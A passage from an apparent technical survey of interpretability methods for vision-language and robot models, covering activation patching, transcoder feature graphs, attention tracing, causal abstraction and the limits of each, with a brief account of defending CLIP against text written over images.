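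However, a simpler explanation for this comparison is that later tokens may have already taken in the image information by layer 15. Overwriting the image tokens would then have little effect, however much they had changed. The text patch also included the final token, so it was bound to do great damage. The result fits the finding that visual information leaves the image tokens before the last layers, but it is weak evidence that those tokens stay the same. In Shanbhag and colleagues' own measurements, the similarity of image tokens from one layer to the next starts to fall at layer 11.

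### Noise or another picture

It is harder to change only one thing in a picture than in a text, where changing a word can be enough, so the first experiments used noise. In *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023) studied BLIP, whose question encoder receives image information through cross-attention. They asked it about the colours of objects in photographs and multiplied all 577 patch vectors by random noise until the answers were wrong. They then restored one internal state at a time from the run without noise. This had much effect only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder.

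Palit and colleagues thought their result could mean that vision and language stay separate until the end, or that the last layers override weaker contributions from earlier ones. They could not explain why parts of the model responded differently to different amounts of noise. They chose a noise level at which restoring a state was neither trivial nor impossible.

Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2024), in *What Do VLMs NOTICE?*, replaced the noise with a second picture that differed in one meaningful respect. They might pair a photograph of a puppy lying on grass with a picture of a goat lying on grass, and the question offered both answers. In BLIP and LLaVA-1.5-7B, noise again pointed only to the last MLP layers, whereas image pairs pointed to the middle ones. BLIP showed a similar pattern when the second picture was an edited version of the original made with an image generator,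 so the result did not depend on natural pairs.

The researchers take this result as evidence that image pairs are more reliable, partly because studies of text models had also found the middle layers important. That agreement is suggestive, but it cannot show which method is more accurate, because nobody knows which layers actually matter in BLIP. The stronger argument for image pairs is that noise is unlike the model's usual input.

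Using image pairs, Golovanevsky and colleagues also found seven heads in LLaVA that mattered in all three of their sets of questions, whether the researchers changed the picture or the answer options. From attention maps, they concluded that these heads mostly reduce attention to a few dominant background patches, and that LLaVA's heads, unlike BLIP's, do not link words to objects. These conclusions cover only heads that matter in every task. Qwen3-VL has the same kind of architecture as LLaVA, and patching showed that its gaze heads do use information from particular regions of a picture.

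The two kinds of corruption also test different things. Noise introduces no competing answer, so restoring any route that carries the right answer can be enough to recover it, whereas with a counterfactual picture the patch has to outweigh a competing answer. This is why Salazar and colleagues got opposite impressions of the text tokens from the two methods, and why a noise experiment may make a backup route look as important as the main one.

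Researchers still use both methods. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* uses noise, while *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) uses an edited copy of the same image.

### Circuits made of connections

A list of important heads and neurons doesn't show which of them pass information to which. In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits made of connections in two vision transformers, an image classifier and the image encoder of OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). In a vision-language model, image encoding finishes before the circuits studied by Nikankin and colleagues begin.

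For each class of object, such as zebras, the researchers cut the object out of 128 photographs and had a program fill the gap with plausible background. Their method then goes through the model's connections one at a time, replacing what each connection carries with its value from the altered picture. It permanently removes the connection if the score of the correct class hardly changes. This removes connections that carry only background information, because the background is the same in both versions.

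In the classifier, fewer than 10 per cent of the connections were enough for almost perfect accuracy on the chosen class. Integrated gradients needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy. Testing every connection directly is much slower, but the comparison suggests that gradient methods can include many connections the task doesn't need, at least in these encoders. Accuracy was measured only on pictures of the chosen class, so it doesn't show whether a zebra circuit would also label a picture of a horse "zebra".

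Żukowska and colleagues therefore also tested whether changing circuits could change behaviour in a predictable way. Writing a word across a photograph can make CLIP name that word instead of the object. They compared pictures with and without the added text to find the circuits behind this effect, then suppressed the activity that the text had caused in those circuits. With large text, the share of successful attacks fell from 39.1 to 2.8 per cent, and accuracy on the attacked pictures rose from 34.7 to 50.0 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 57.0 to 55.8 per cent. Random circuits of the same size did not give the same protection. When the text was in a border around the picture, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures more, by 7.2 points.

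### From answers to robot movements

Some robots use a vision-language model to interpret a camera image and an instruction, and a second network, the action expert, to turn the result into movements. Two studies from October 2026 applied patching to these vision-language-action models. Both traced information beyond the words of an answer, though neither looked for circuits of individual heads or neurons.

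*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) reports experiments on π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The researchers used pairs of inputs in which either two objects in the scene had swapped places or the instruction named a different object. They measured how far a patch moved the robot's planned path towards the other target, where 0 means no effect and 1 means all the way. In MolmoBot, the action expert reads from all 36 layers of the vision-language model, but patching what it read from layer 24 alone moved the path more than halfway. Patching three layers around it moved the path almost 70 per cent of the way.

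They then trained a version of MolmoBot with connections only at layers 23 to 25. It succeeded in 46.7 per cent of 3,000 simulated trials, compared with 46.9 per cent for the original, and used a third less computation. A network can adapt during training to whatever connections remain, so this result alone would not show that the original relied on those layers. A control helps to show that it did. When the researchers adapted the original to use a single layer, it succeeded in 44.5 per cent of trials with layer 24 but only 17.8 per cent with layer 12.

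Inside the vision-language part, patching the object's name in the early to middle layers changed which object the robot went for. In later layers, the target's location was in the text tokens after the name, much as Qwen3-VL passes a pointer from the shape word to the end of the prompt. In π0.5 the location was also in the image tokens, which can attend to the instruction in that model but not in the other two.

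Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, changed only the instructions and patched the action experts of π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had some of the largest effects. Replacing an object's name with the name of something absent from the scene had surprisingly little effect, which suggests that the models often take the target from the picture. They compared every movement with the one for the original instruction, so they could tell that a word had influenced the robot but not whether the robot had understood it.

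They also compared attribution patching, which used a single gradient, with activation patching of the same layers. The correlation between the two methods was 0.946 in GR00T but only 0.089 in π0.5. For reversed directions in π0.5, the gradient method predicted a positive effect at several layers where the real effect was strongly negative. A gradient-based ranking may therefore work well in one model and fail in another with a similar purpose, so researchers who use it on a new architecture need to patch at least a sample of the components directly.

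## Feature graphs built with transcoders

A circuit of heads and neurons identifies the components that affect an answer, but not what each one represents. Suppose the circuit for the star question includes neuron 4,117 in layer 12. A researcher still has to find out what makes that neuron active, and there may be no simple answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. One likely reason is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. If neuron 4,117 responds to star shapes, road signs and French verbs, its activity on the star strip doesn't show which of these the model has detected.

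### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rebuilds a model's activation vector from a long list of features, only a few of which may be active at once. This restriction favours features that each represent a single recurring pattern, which people can often label. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, found that sparse autoencoders also work in vision encoders such as CLIP, where the features had more consistent meanings than the original neurons.

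A transcoder has the same form, but it receives the input to an MLP and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \operatorname{TopK}\big(\operatorname{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \operatorname{MLP}(x) \approx W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *x* is the MLP's input, *z* lists the feature activations, and TopK keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. Each transcoder feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the residual stream, so a researcher can follow the computation from one feature to the next. An autoencoder can show that a "T shape" feature is active after layer 8, but not which earlier features led the MLP to produce it.

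Yang and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Gemma 3 4B's 34 MLPs. Each transcoder had 163,840 features, 16 times as many as the MLP has neurons, and kept the 48 most active at each token. Forty-eight may be too few for image tokens. *Prisma* (2025), a paper on a toolkit for studying vision models, reports that autoencoders for one CLIP encoder need about 500 active features per image patch. The figure for the language model GPT-2 Small is 12 to 74 per token. The CLIP figure may not carry over to Gemma, because Gemma's decoder may represent images more compactly than an encoder does.

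### From a replacement model to a graph

Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic first swap every MLP for transcoder features, which gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer language model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on only half of their test prompts. Each layer's errors feed into the next and build up.

Researchers then fit the replacement model to a single prompt. They run the original model on that prompt and record its attention patterns, the factors by which normalisation rescales each vector, and the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction of it. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at these values and add the differences back as error nodes. The resulting local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. Because the error nodes guarantee this match, it is not evidence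 that the two models work in the same way.

Once these quantities are frozen, the inputs to each feature simply add up. For a source feature *s* and a later target *t*, Yang and colleagues write the edge between them as

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = f_{\text{dec}}^{(s)\top}\, J\, f_{\text{enc}}^{(t)}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s\to t}$$

where *a* is the source's activation and *w* is the virtual weight, the amount by which the target's input would change for each unit of that activation. To find it, they take the source's decoder vector, carry it through the frozen attention and normalisation (the matrix *J*), and measure how well it matches the target's encoder vector. The target's total input is *h*. An error node can feed into later features but has no inputs of its own, so a path that leads back to one stops there.

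### A graph with three features

A greatly simplified graph for the star question might have three features. "T shape" is active at an image token in the second panel, and "name a letter" is active at the final token. Both feed "say T", a later feature at the final token.

| Source | Activation | Virtual weight to "say T" | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| "T shape" | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| "Name a letter" | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
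| Error node | | | 0.5 |

The virtual weight of 1.2 includes the effect of attention. If one head connects the image token to the final token, and the virtual weight would be 2.0 with an attention weight of 1, then an attention weight of 0.6 gives 0.6 × 2.0 = 1.2. The total input to "say T" is 3.5, of which 14 per cent comes from the error node. If each unit of "say T" adds 0.8 to the logit for T, the feature contributes 3.5 × 0.8 = 2.8.

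The graph also predicts that halving "T shape" should reduce the input to "say T" from 3.5 to 2.3, and the contribution of "say T" to the logit from 2.8 to 1.84. A researcher can test this by making the same change in the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from their language model, the measured effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

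Real graphs are far larger. In Ameisen and colleagues' work, around a hundred features were active per token, and even short prompts could produce graphs with millions of edges. Pruning typically removed 90 per cent of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by 20 per cent. People then grouped features with similar roles by hand.

### What frozen attention leaves out

The graph takes the attention weight of 0.6 as given. Suppose the user asks about the heart instead of the star. Gemma's image tokens cannot attend to the question, so "T shape" still has an activation of 2.0. But the final token may now give the second panel an attention weight of only 0.02, which reduces the edge from 2.4 to 0.08. The graph shows that the T now barely reaches the final token, but not why the attention weight fell. The word "star" might have no edge leading to "say T", even though replacing it with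 "heart" changes the answer.

A graph of this kind therefore shows what information the model carried from image to text, but not why it attended to that part of the image. Ameisen and colleagues report the same limitation in their own graphs. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to features at the option labelled B, but it did not show how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step worked through attention. They describe their graphs as "essentially useless" in many such cases.

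Answering questions about pictures often depends on the same kind of selection. The heads that find and track panels in Qwen3-VL work by directing attention, so a graph with frozen attention would include the effects of their attention patterns but not show how those patterns are computed. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in the text-to-image model FLUX.1, has the same gap because it also holds attention fixed.

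### Tracing attention itself

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step for text. If autoencoders express the residual streams at two positions as sums of features, a head's attention score between those positions becomes a sum over pairs:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i,j} a_i\,b_j\,\big(u_i^{\top}\,W_{QK}\,v_j\big) + \text{bias and error terms}$$

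Features have activations *a* and directions *u* at the reading position, and activations *b* and directions *v* at the other position. The matrix *W_QK* combines the head's query and key weights. Suppose the word "star" activates a feature at strength 2, a "star outline" feature has strength 3 at an image token, and their interaction is 0.5. The pair then adds 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 to the score. If the head's attention is divided among four image tokens and the other three score 0, this one receives 87 per cent of it. The explanation would then include why the head attends to the second panel. Kamath and colleagues also calculate how much each head contributes to each edge, so they know which heads' scores to examine.

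They used the method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges the statement that a banana is yellow. They found one group of heads that attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another that does so when they don't. Replacing some of the "yellow" information in these heads' queries with "red" changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". In another test, they had to alter 3 to 10 per cent of the model's heads to stop it from repeating a name. When they kept the other heads' attention fixed, altering fewer than half as many was enough. Other heads had apparently been compensating, much as Qwen3-VL's text tokens can supply a letter when its gaze heads cannot.

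Because Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, the effects that pass through MLPs no longer add up exactly. Their method also explains each position's attention score separately, although softmax makes each position's attention weight depend on the scores of all positions. A head may attend to the second panel partly because something lowered the scores of the other panels, and researchers have to look for such effects by hand.

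*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead finds small sets of directions in query and key vectors that account for attention scores in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. These experiments also used text. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still list extending transcoder methods to attention patterns as an open question. The Gemma graphs described next hold attention fixed.

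### Planets and sums in Gemma 3

To interpret their graphs, Yang and colleagues first labeled each feature using the text and images that activated it most. An active image token doesn't show what in the image activated the feature, so they added attention rollout maps from the vision encoder. They acknowledge that these maps sometimes miss the relevant region, which makes the labels of visual features less certain than those of text features.

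Most features in the lower layers responded to only pictures or only text. From about layer 20 of 34, Yang and colleagues found features that responded to both, including one for pictures of Mars and the word "Mars". A feature for numbers from 0 to 5, which image tokens activated in a lower layer, may be an earlier example. Visual information could also reach the text tokens before layer 20, because a text token could represent it with purely visual features.

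One graph came from a picture of a simple sum, such as 1 + 2. Some features responded to the numeral for the answer, 3, and others to groups of three objects. One responded to charts, with attention roughly around the 3 on the axis. Yang and colleagues concluded that the model does some of the addition in visual form. But they suggest in their supplement that a group of non-visual features for mathematical operations, in the middle to upper layers, performs the sum, and they did not analyse that group further. They also say it is hard to distinguish features that carry out a calculation from features that represent its result. A visual feature for 3 might be active because the model has already computed the answer, so its activity is weak evidence that the addition itself was visual.

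Their clearest intervention used the prompt "This is the planet" with pictures of Mars and Earth. While the model processed the Mars picture, they suppressed the middle-layer visual features for Mars and activated those they had found for Earth. Features in later layers and the model's output changed to Earth. The Mars picture also activated features for rockets and space shuttles, although it contained neither, and a picture of a sea otter activated a feature for sea lions. An active feature may therefore reflect an association rather than something in the picture.

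### The sixth finger

Yang and colleagues also traced an error in which the model answered 5 when given an image of a hand with six fingers and the prompt "The number of fingers in the image is". The graph had a path from the image tokens through features that combined the appearance of a hand with the number five. They found no feature for six or six objects, and the logit for 6 was no higher than for unrelated digits such as 1 or 7. The model seems to have relied on a learned association between hands and the number five instead of counting.

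This account is plausible, but the graph does not show the cause. The encoder may not have represented the extra finger clearly, or the decoder may have ignored it. The paper's main text describes features for 6 as suppressed, whereas the supplement reports finding none. The graph cannot settle the question because it contains only active features. Ameisen and colleagues warn that a feature can affect an answer by being inactive, if other features have switched it off. They look for such cases by comparing pairs of prompts. The same method could be used here, comparing the picture with an edited copy in which the hand has five fingers. If the image tokens barely differed, the encoder would be the likelier source of the error. If they differed clearly but the later features did not, the problem would be in the decoder.

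### How much the interventions prove

Yang and colleagues write that their framework "proves these circuits are causal and controllable". The Mars experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a group of features can together determine which planet the model names. It changed many features at once, so it did not test the graph's edges individually. People chose and grouped the features, and the researchers judged the results by inspection. They report no success rate over many pictures and no comparison with random features, both of which Gandikota and colleagues provided for the attention heads they studied in Qwen3-VL. All the graphs came from one model.

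Yang and colleagues intervened in the replacement model, where transcoders substitute for the MLPs, and they do not report how often this model gives the same answers as the original Gemma. Replacement may be especially difficult for pictures. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), replacing the late MLPs of a vision encoder did little harm, but replacing every layer at every image token reduced performance. If Gemma's replacement behaves differently on a picture, a successful patch shows how the replacement works, but not necessarily how Gemma does. Making the same changes in the original model would test this directly.

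### Comparing transcoders with autoencoders

Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models*, trained transcoders and autoencoders on Gemma 3 4B, each with 40,960 features per layer and 64 active at a time. They reconstructed the MLP outputs about equally well, with the transcoders leaving 4.9 per cent of the variance unexplained and the autoencoders 4.8 per cent.

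They used the features to find the image patches that mattered for each word in a caption. For every feature at a patch, they multiplied its activation by a gradient-based estimate of its decoder vector's effect on the word's logit. They summed these products to score each patch, then removed the ten highest-scoring patches. In their examples, removing the patches ranked highest with transcoder features lowered the word's probability more than removing those ranked highest with autoencoder features.

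They present this as evidence that transcoders describe the computation more faithfully, but they show individual pictures rather than averages over many captions. The scoring method also makes the result hard to interpret. The sum of every feature's activation times its decoder vector is the reconstructed MLP output, apart from a constant bias. Both networks reconstruct the same output with similar accuracy, so if the patch scores are simple sums, the two maps should be almost the same, and any differences come from the biases and reconstruction errors. A map computed directly from the MLP output and the gradient, without using features, would show whether the transcoders had added anything.

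Damianos and colleagues also ran a control that paired questions such as "What is 20 + 30?" with unrelated photographs. Removing the highest-scoring patches hardly changed the answers. This is reassuring about the model, but removing random patches would also have had little effect if the model was ignoring the photograph. The graphs are more relevant evidence because they showed very few connections between the image tokens and the answer.

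Almost none of the features had a single meaning by a strict test. Only four of the 40,960 features in a layer responded to just one token (a word or word piece), while about half responded to between 21 and 100. The test may be too strict, because a feature for dogs should respond to "dog", "puppy" and "terrier". But 45 features responded to all 2,413 tokens in the sample, and those would be hard to label usefully.

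### Predicting hallucinations from a graph's shape

A graph could also be useful without labels if its shape helped predict errors. Damianos and colleagues studied 150 of Gemma's answers to questions designed to provoke hallucinations. GPT-5 had judged 100 of the answers to be hallucinated and 50 correct. The researchers described each graph with five numbers, including the average path length, the distance between connected tokens and how evenly the activity was spread over features. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict from these numbers which answers were hallucinated.

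It reached an AUC of 0.68, so it would score a randomly chosen hallucinated answer above a randomly chosen correct one 68 per cent of the time. Guessing should give 0.5, but the random baseline scored 0.55 in this small sample. Damianos and colleagues call the signal modest and do not claim it competes with detectors that examine the output.

The most influential of the five numbers was the distance between connected tokens, which averaged 69.6 for correct answers and 64.5 for hallucinated ones. This distance probably depends partly on the lengths of the prompt and answer. A classifier given only those lengths might do as well, but the researchers did not test one. If the signal proves reliable, it could help a user decide which answers to check, but it would not explain why a particular answer was wrong.

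### Combining two sets of features

Grouping features into nodes is most useful if the groups act like separate parts. Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B with a sparse autoencoder at layer 21. One set of features was more active on a particular type of visual puzzle, and the other was more active in complex reasoning than in plain description. Zhou changed their strength at the image tokens:

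$$h' = h + \sum_{j \in S}(\lambda - 1)\,z_j f_j$$

Here *S* is the chosen set, *z* is a feature's activation, *f* is its decoder vector and *λ* is the scale. Scaling the first set with *λ* = 2 raised accuracy on the test puzzles by 0.37 points, while scaling the two sets together with *λ* = 0.5 lowered it by 1.71 points. On NLVR2, whose questions are about pairs of photographs, the same changes raised accuracy by 2.54 points and lowered it by 6.29, respectively. Zhou concludes that features that help individually interfere with one another when combined.

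Based on the formula, accuracy may have fallen simply because the experiment weakened the two combined sets. It scaled the single set by 2, which doubles its features, and the combined sets by 0.5, which halves theirs. Zhou chose these scales to make the changes equal in size, but they go in opposite directions. Weakening useful features should lower accuracy even if the sets combine without interfering. Sets with shuffled membership also lost about 0.7 points at either scale, so some of the harm may come from disturbing the model at all. A fair test of interference would double both sets together and compare the result with doubling each one alone.

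Zhou has better evidence that the features matter. Zeroing the first set changed 57 per cent of the model's answers, although the set made up less than 0.5 per cent of the autoencoder's features.

### What a graph costs

Yang and colleagues trained their transcoders on eight H100 processors for about 60 hours, or 480 H100-hours. Computing one graph for a simple question took 20 minutes on a single H100. Identifying what its roughly 1,000 features responded to took another 20 H100-hours, 60 times the compute. The smaller networks that Damianos and colleagues trained took about seven hours per layer on an older A100, or roughly 240 hours for one set covering all 34 layers.

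Images are part of the reason labelling features takes so many resources. A paragraph of a few hundred tokens can provide hundreds of useful examples of what activates a feature. An image takes up 256 tokens in Gemma, but Yang and colleagues say that in a typical case all of them together may be no more informative than one text token.

Better transcoders would take more compute to train. Yang and colleagues often saw near-duplicate visual features in successive layers, and suggest using cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the input through features with a cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37 per cent with a separate transcoder for each layer. But a cross-layer transcoder needs an extra decoder in each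 layer for every later layer. In a 34-layer model, this means about nine times as many parameters for the same number of features. Barez and colleagues estimate that training cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 9B, a text-only model, takes about 3,844 H100-hours.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports that choosing the most active features across all layers together, instead of a fixed number in each layer, raised the share that features account for by a further four percentage points. Its evaluation used 100 prompts, which the paper calls substantial given the computation each graph requires. At 20 H100-hours per graph, labelling the features separately for 500 pictures, the number of pairs on which Gandikota and colleagues tested their attention heads, would take 10,000 H100-hours, about 20 times as many as training the transcoders.

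## What a faithful account of internal computation has to show

A log of tool calls and a graph of internal features could both support the statement that a model found the star and then read the letter. The log is much easier to check because a crop is a picture. Anyone can see which panel it shows, and an experimenter can test whether replacing it changes the answer. Nothing inside Gemma 3 is labeled "location of the star", so a researcher has to propose a variable that represents it and then defend that choice.

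| | Tool call | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the step | The log records the crop and its coordinates | The researcher proposes a variable and searches for where the model holds it |
| Knowing what it means | Anyone can look at the crop | The researcher has to show that the activity tracks the star's location and not, say, the most prominent letter |
| Replacing it | Return a different crop | Copy activations from another run, which may put the network in a state it never reaches by itself |
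| Access | Control of the tool is enough | The researcher needs the weights, or at least the activations |
| Evidence that it mattered | The answer follows the substituted crop | The answer changes as the explanation predicts, and the model uses the same variable in ordinary runs |

The log records the crop, but not the internal computation by which the model reads the letter from it. Outside researchers can swap the crops given to a commercial model, but tracing its features requires access to its internals. Ameisen and colleagues had that access to Claude 3.5 Haiku because they work at Anthropic.

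### Matching an algorithm to a network

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) starts from the point that an open model's weights are, in one sense, a perfectly faithful explanation of it, since they determine everything it does. But a list of weights helps nobody understand the model, so a useful explanation has to be a simpler algorithm. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simpler algorithm correctly summarizes a more detailed system, and Geiger and colleagues propose it as a common foundation for activation patching, circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders.

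For the star question, the algorithm could have two steps. It first finds *P*, the panel that contains the requested shape, and then outputs the letter in panel *P*. Suppose a researcher thinks that an internal variable *Z* plays the role of *P*. The test takes a target input *x_t* and a source input *x_s*, and swaps the variable in both the algorithm *A* and the network *N*:

$$\hat y_A = f_A\big(x_t,\; P \leftarrow P(x_s)\big), \qquad \hat y_N = f_N\big(x_t,\; Z \leftarrow Z(x_s)\big)$$

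If the star is in panel 2 of the target and the source's answer is in panel 4, the algorithm now outputs the letter in the target's panel 4, and the network should do the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two outputs agree. Gandikota and colleagues in effect ran this test when they patched the final token in Qwen3-VL-8B, and at the best layer the two outputs usually agreed.

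*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement alone doesn't show where the network holds each variable. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, therefore gives each variable in the algorithm its own, non-overlapping set of network variables. Because a network may also spread a variable over many neurons, researchers first apply an invertible function, the alignment map, which re-describes the activations in new coordinates. They then swap one coordinate and convert the result back.

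Suppose the sum of two neurons' activations encodes the location, and their difference encodes something else. In the target run the neurons are at 3 and 1, so the sum is 4 and the difference is 2. In the source run they are at 1 and 5, so the sum is 6. Replacing the target's sum with the source's while keeping the target's difference puts the neurons at 4 and 2. Neither neuron had that value in either run, so patching individual neurons cannot make this change.

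Researchers seldom know the right coordinates in advance. A method called distributed alignment search learns them by adjusting the map until swaps produce the answers the algorithm predicts. The researcher then tests the map on new pairs. A good score should be interpreted cautiously, because the map was trained to produce the result the researcher hopes to find.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

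Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The network was small enough to list every possible circuit, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly by themselves. These circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each as a set of logic gates. The researchers also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the neurons with perfect interchange accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

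XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from added noise, so an explanation can be tested on only a few cases. Méloux and colleagues found that networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. But the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones.

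Studies of real language models suggest that many of these alternatives may be less different than they look. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five text models for one task, copying a word that had followed the same words earlier in the prompt. They used groups of words that differed only in how common they were in the training data. The circuits contained different connections, but each worked about as well on the other groups as on its own. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. The same tests did detect a difference in small models that had learned two separate rules, which makes the failure to find one in the text models more convincing.

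Different circuits can also reflect different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four text tasks and compared 136 pairs of variants. Each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in only 43 pairs. In 86 pairs just one of the two circuits did, and in seven neither did. A circuit that Qwen2.5-7B used to recall the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that question but 0.27 on the same question about the eighth object. A circuit found only on strips with the star in the first panel might likewise fail when the star is in the last panel.

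Comparing lists of components is therefore a poor way to tell whether two circuits differ. Running each circuit on the other's inputs is a better test. The findings also depend on how finely a circuit is defined. Li and Subramani found that circuits of whole heads and MLPs were consistent within a task but looked much the same for unrelated tasks, while circuits of individual neurons were specific to a task but inconsistent. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that keeping every connection that leaves a chosen component, rather than only those in the circuit, could raise accuracy by up to 85 points. Nikankin and colleagues scored circuits of components, so their 80 per cent threshold tests whether the right components are present but not which connections between them matter.

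Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation needs to be unique. It might be enough for it to predict the model's behaviour or help people control it. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. How unique an explanation must be depends on what it claims. If two circuits use different heads to find the star and read its letter, both support the statement that the model read the star's panel. The researcher doesn't have to choose between them, but does have to rule out a circuit that picks the most prominent letter, because it contradicts that statement. The model's confidence may also matter. In the language models tested in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), uncertain answers had alternative circuits more often than confident ones did.

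### Mappings that fit too much

A more serious objection is that the alignment map can do the computation credited to the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any invertible function, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it. The two main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, and that every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output. An unrestricted map can then recover the whole input from the activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and choose activations that make the network give that answer.

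Their experiments went further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. They used sentences in which one person gives something to another, and the model has to name the recipient. With a flexible map, untrained models with random weights reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on new sentences, but accuracy was low when those sentences used names that had not appeared in training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy generally rose with the model's ability.

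One remedy is to allow only linear maps and test them on content not used to train them. For the star question, a researcher could train the map on some letters and shapes and test it on others. This restriction assumes that the model represents the variable linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are not represented this way.

Linear maps can mislead too. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a map can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that records a fact the model doesn't use for the task and one that controls the output. For example, suppose a model ignores the star and always names the most prominent letter. Its activity includes a number *s*, which makes it answer T when positive and K when negative. It also includes a number *d*, which the model never uses, that is +1 when the star is in panel 2 and −1 when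 it is in panel 4. In both of the following pictures, the star contains a prominent T, so the model happens to be right. The target also has a K in panel 4.

| | *d* | *s* | *u* = *d* | *w* = *s* − 2*d* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, star in panel 2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | T |
| Source, star in panel 4 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +3 | T |
| Target with the source's *u* | −1 | −3 | −1 | −1 | K |

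Swapping *u* changes the answer to K, as the find-then-read algorithm predicts. But the map created the connection between location and answer. Changing *d* alone would have left *s* at +1 and the answer at T.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found the same thing in real text models. In one, they could make the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the next verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't depend on gender. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found a two-dimensional subspace that appeared to hold the carried 1 in sums such as 27 + 64. Swapping it could change 91 to 81. Yet removing the subspace lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, and removing random subspaces left it at 99.1. They used maps slightly more flexible than rotations, which did worse in both tasks. But they also proved that rotations can produce such false features under stricter conditions.

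Removing the variable is a useful check, but vision-language models often have other components that can do the same job. Qwen3-VL-8B still answers most letter questions without its gaze heads, so the removal test alone would have suggested that those heads play no real part in the answers. A better reason to trust the patching results for those heads is that Gandikota and colleagues patched existing parts of attention heads rather than training a map, which could have introduced a connection the model didn't have. They did search many heads for large effects, which is a milder form of fitting, but they guarded against it by testing new pairs and random heads.

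### States that the model never reaches

Patching also assumes that the altered network is still in a realistic state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily this assumption fails. Suppose a model's normal states for one category all lie within a circle of radius 1, centred on the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both normal states, but combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found abnormal states with three common methods, including distributed alignment search and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction.

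An abnormal state is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part, but dangerous if it activates a pathway the model doesn't normally use, especially when that pathway produces the answer the researcher predicted. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a continuing dispute about how common such cases are. Training the alignment map to stay close to normal states can help. Grant and colleagues did this in a 7-billion-parameter model without losing interchange accuracy.

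The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes a direct check. It measures how far a patched activation *a* lies from the mean *μ* of normal ones, allowing for their covariance *Σ*:

$$D = \sqrt{(a-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(a-\mu)}$$

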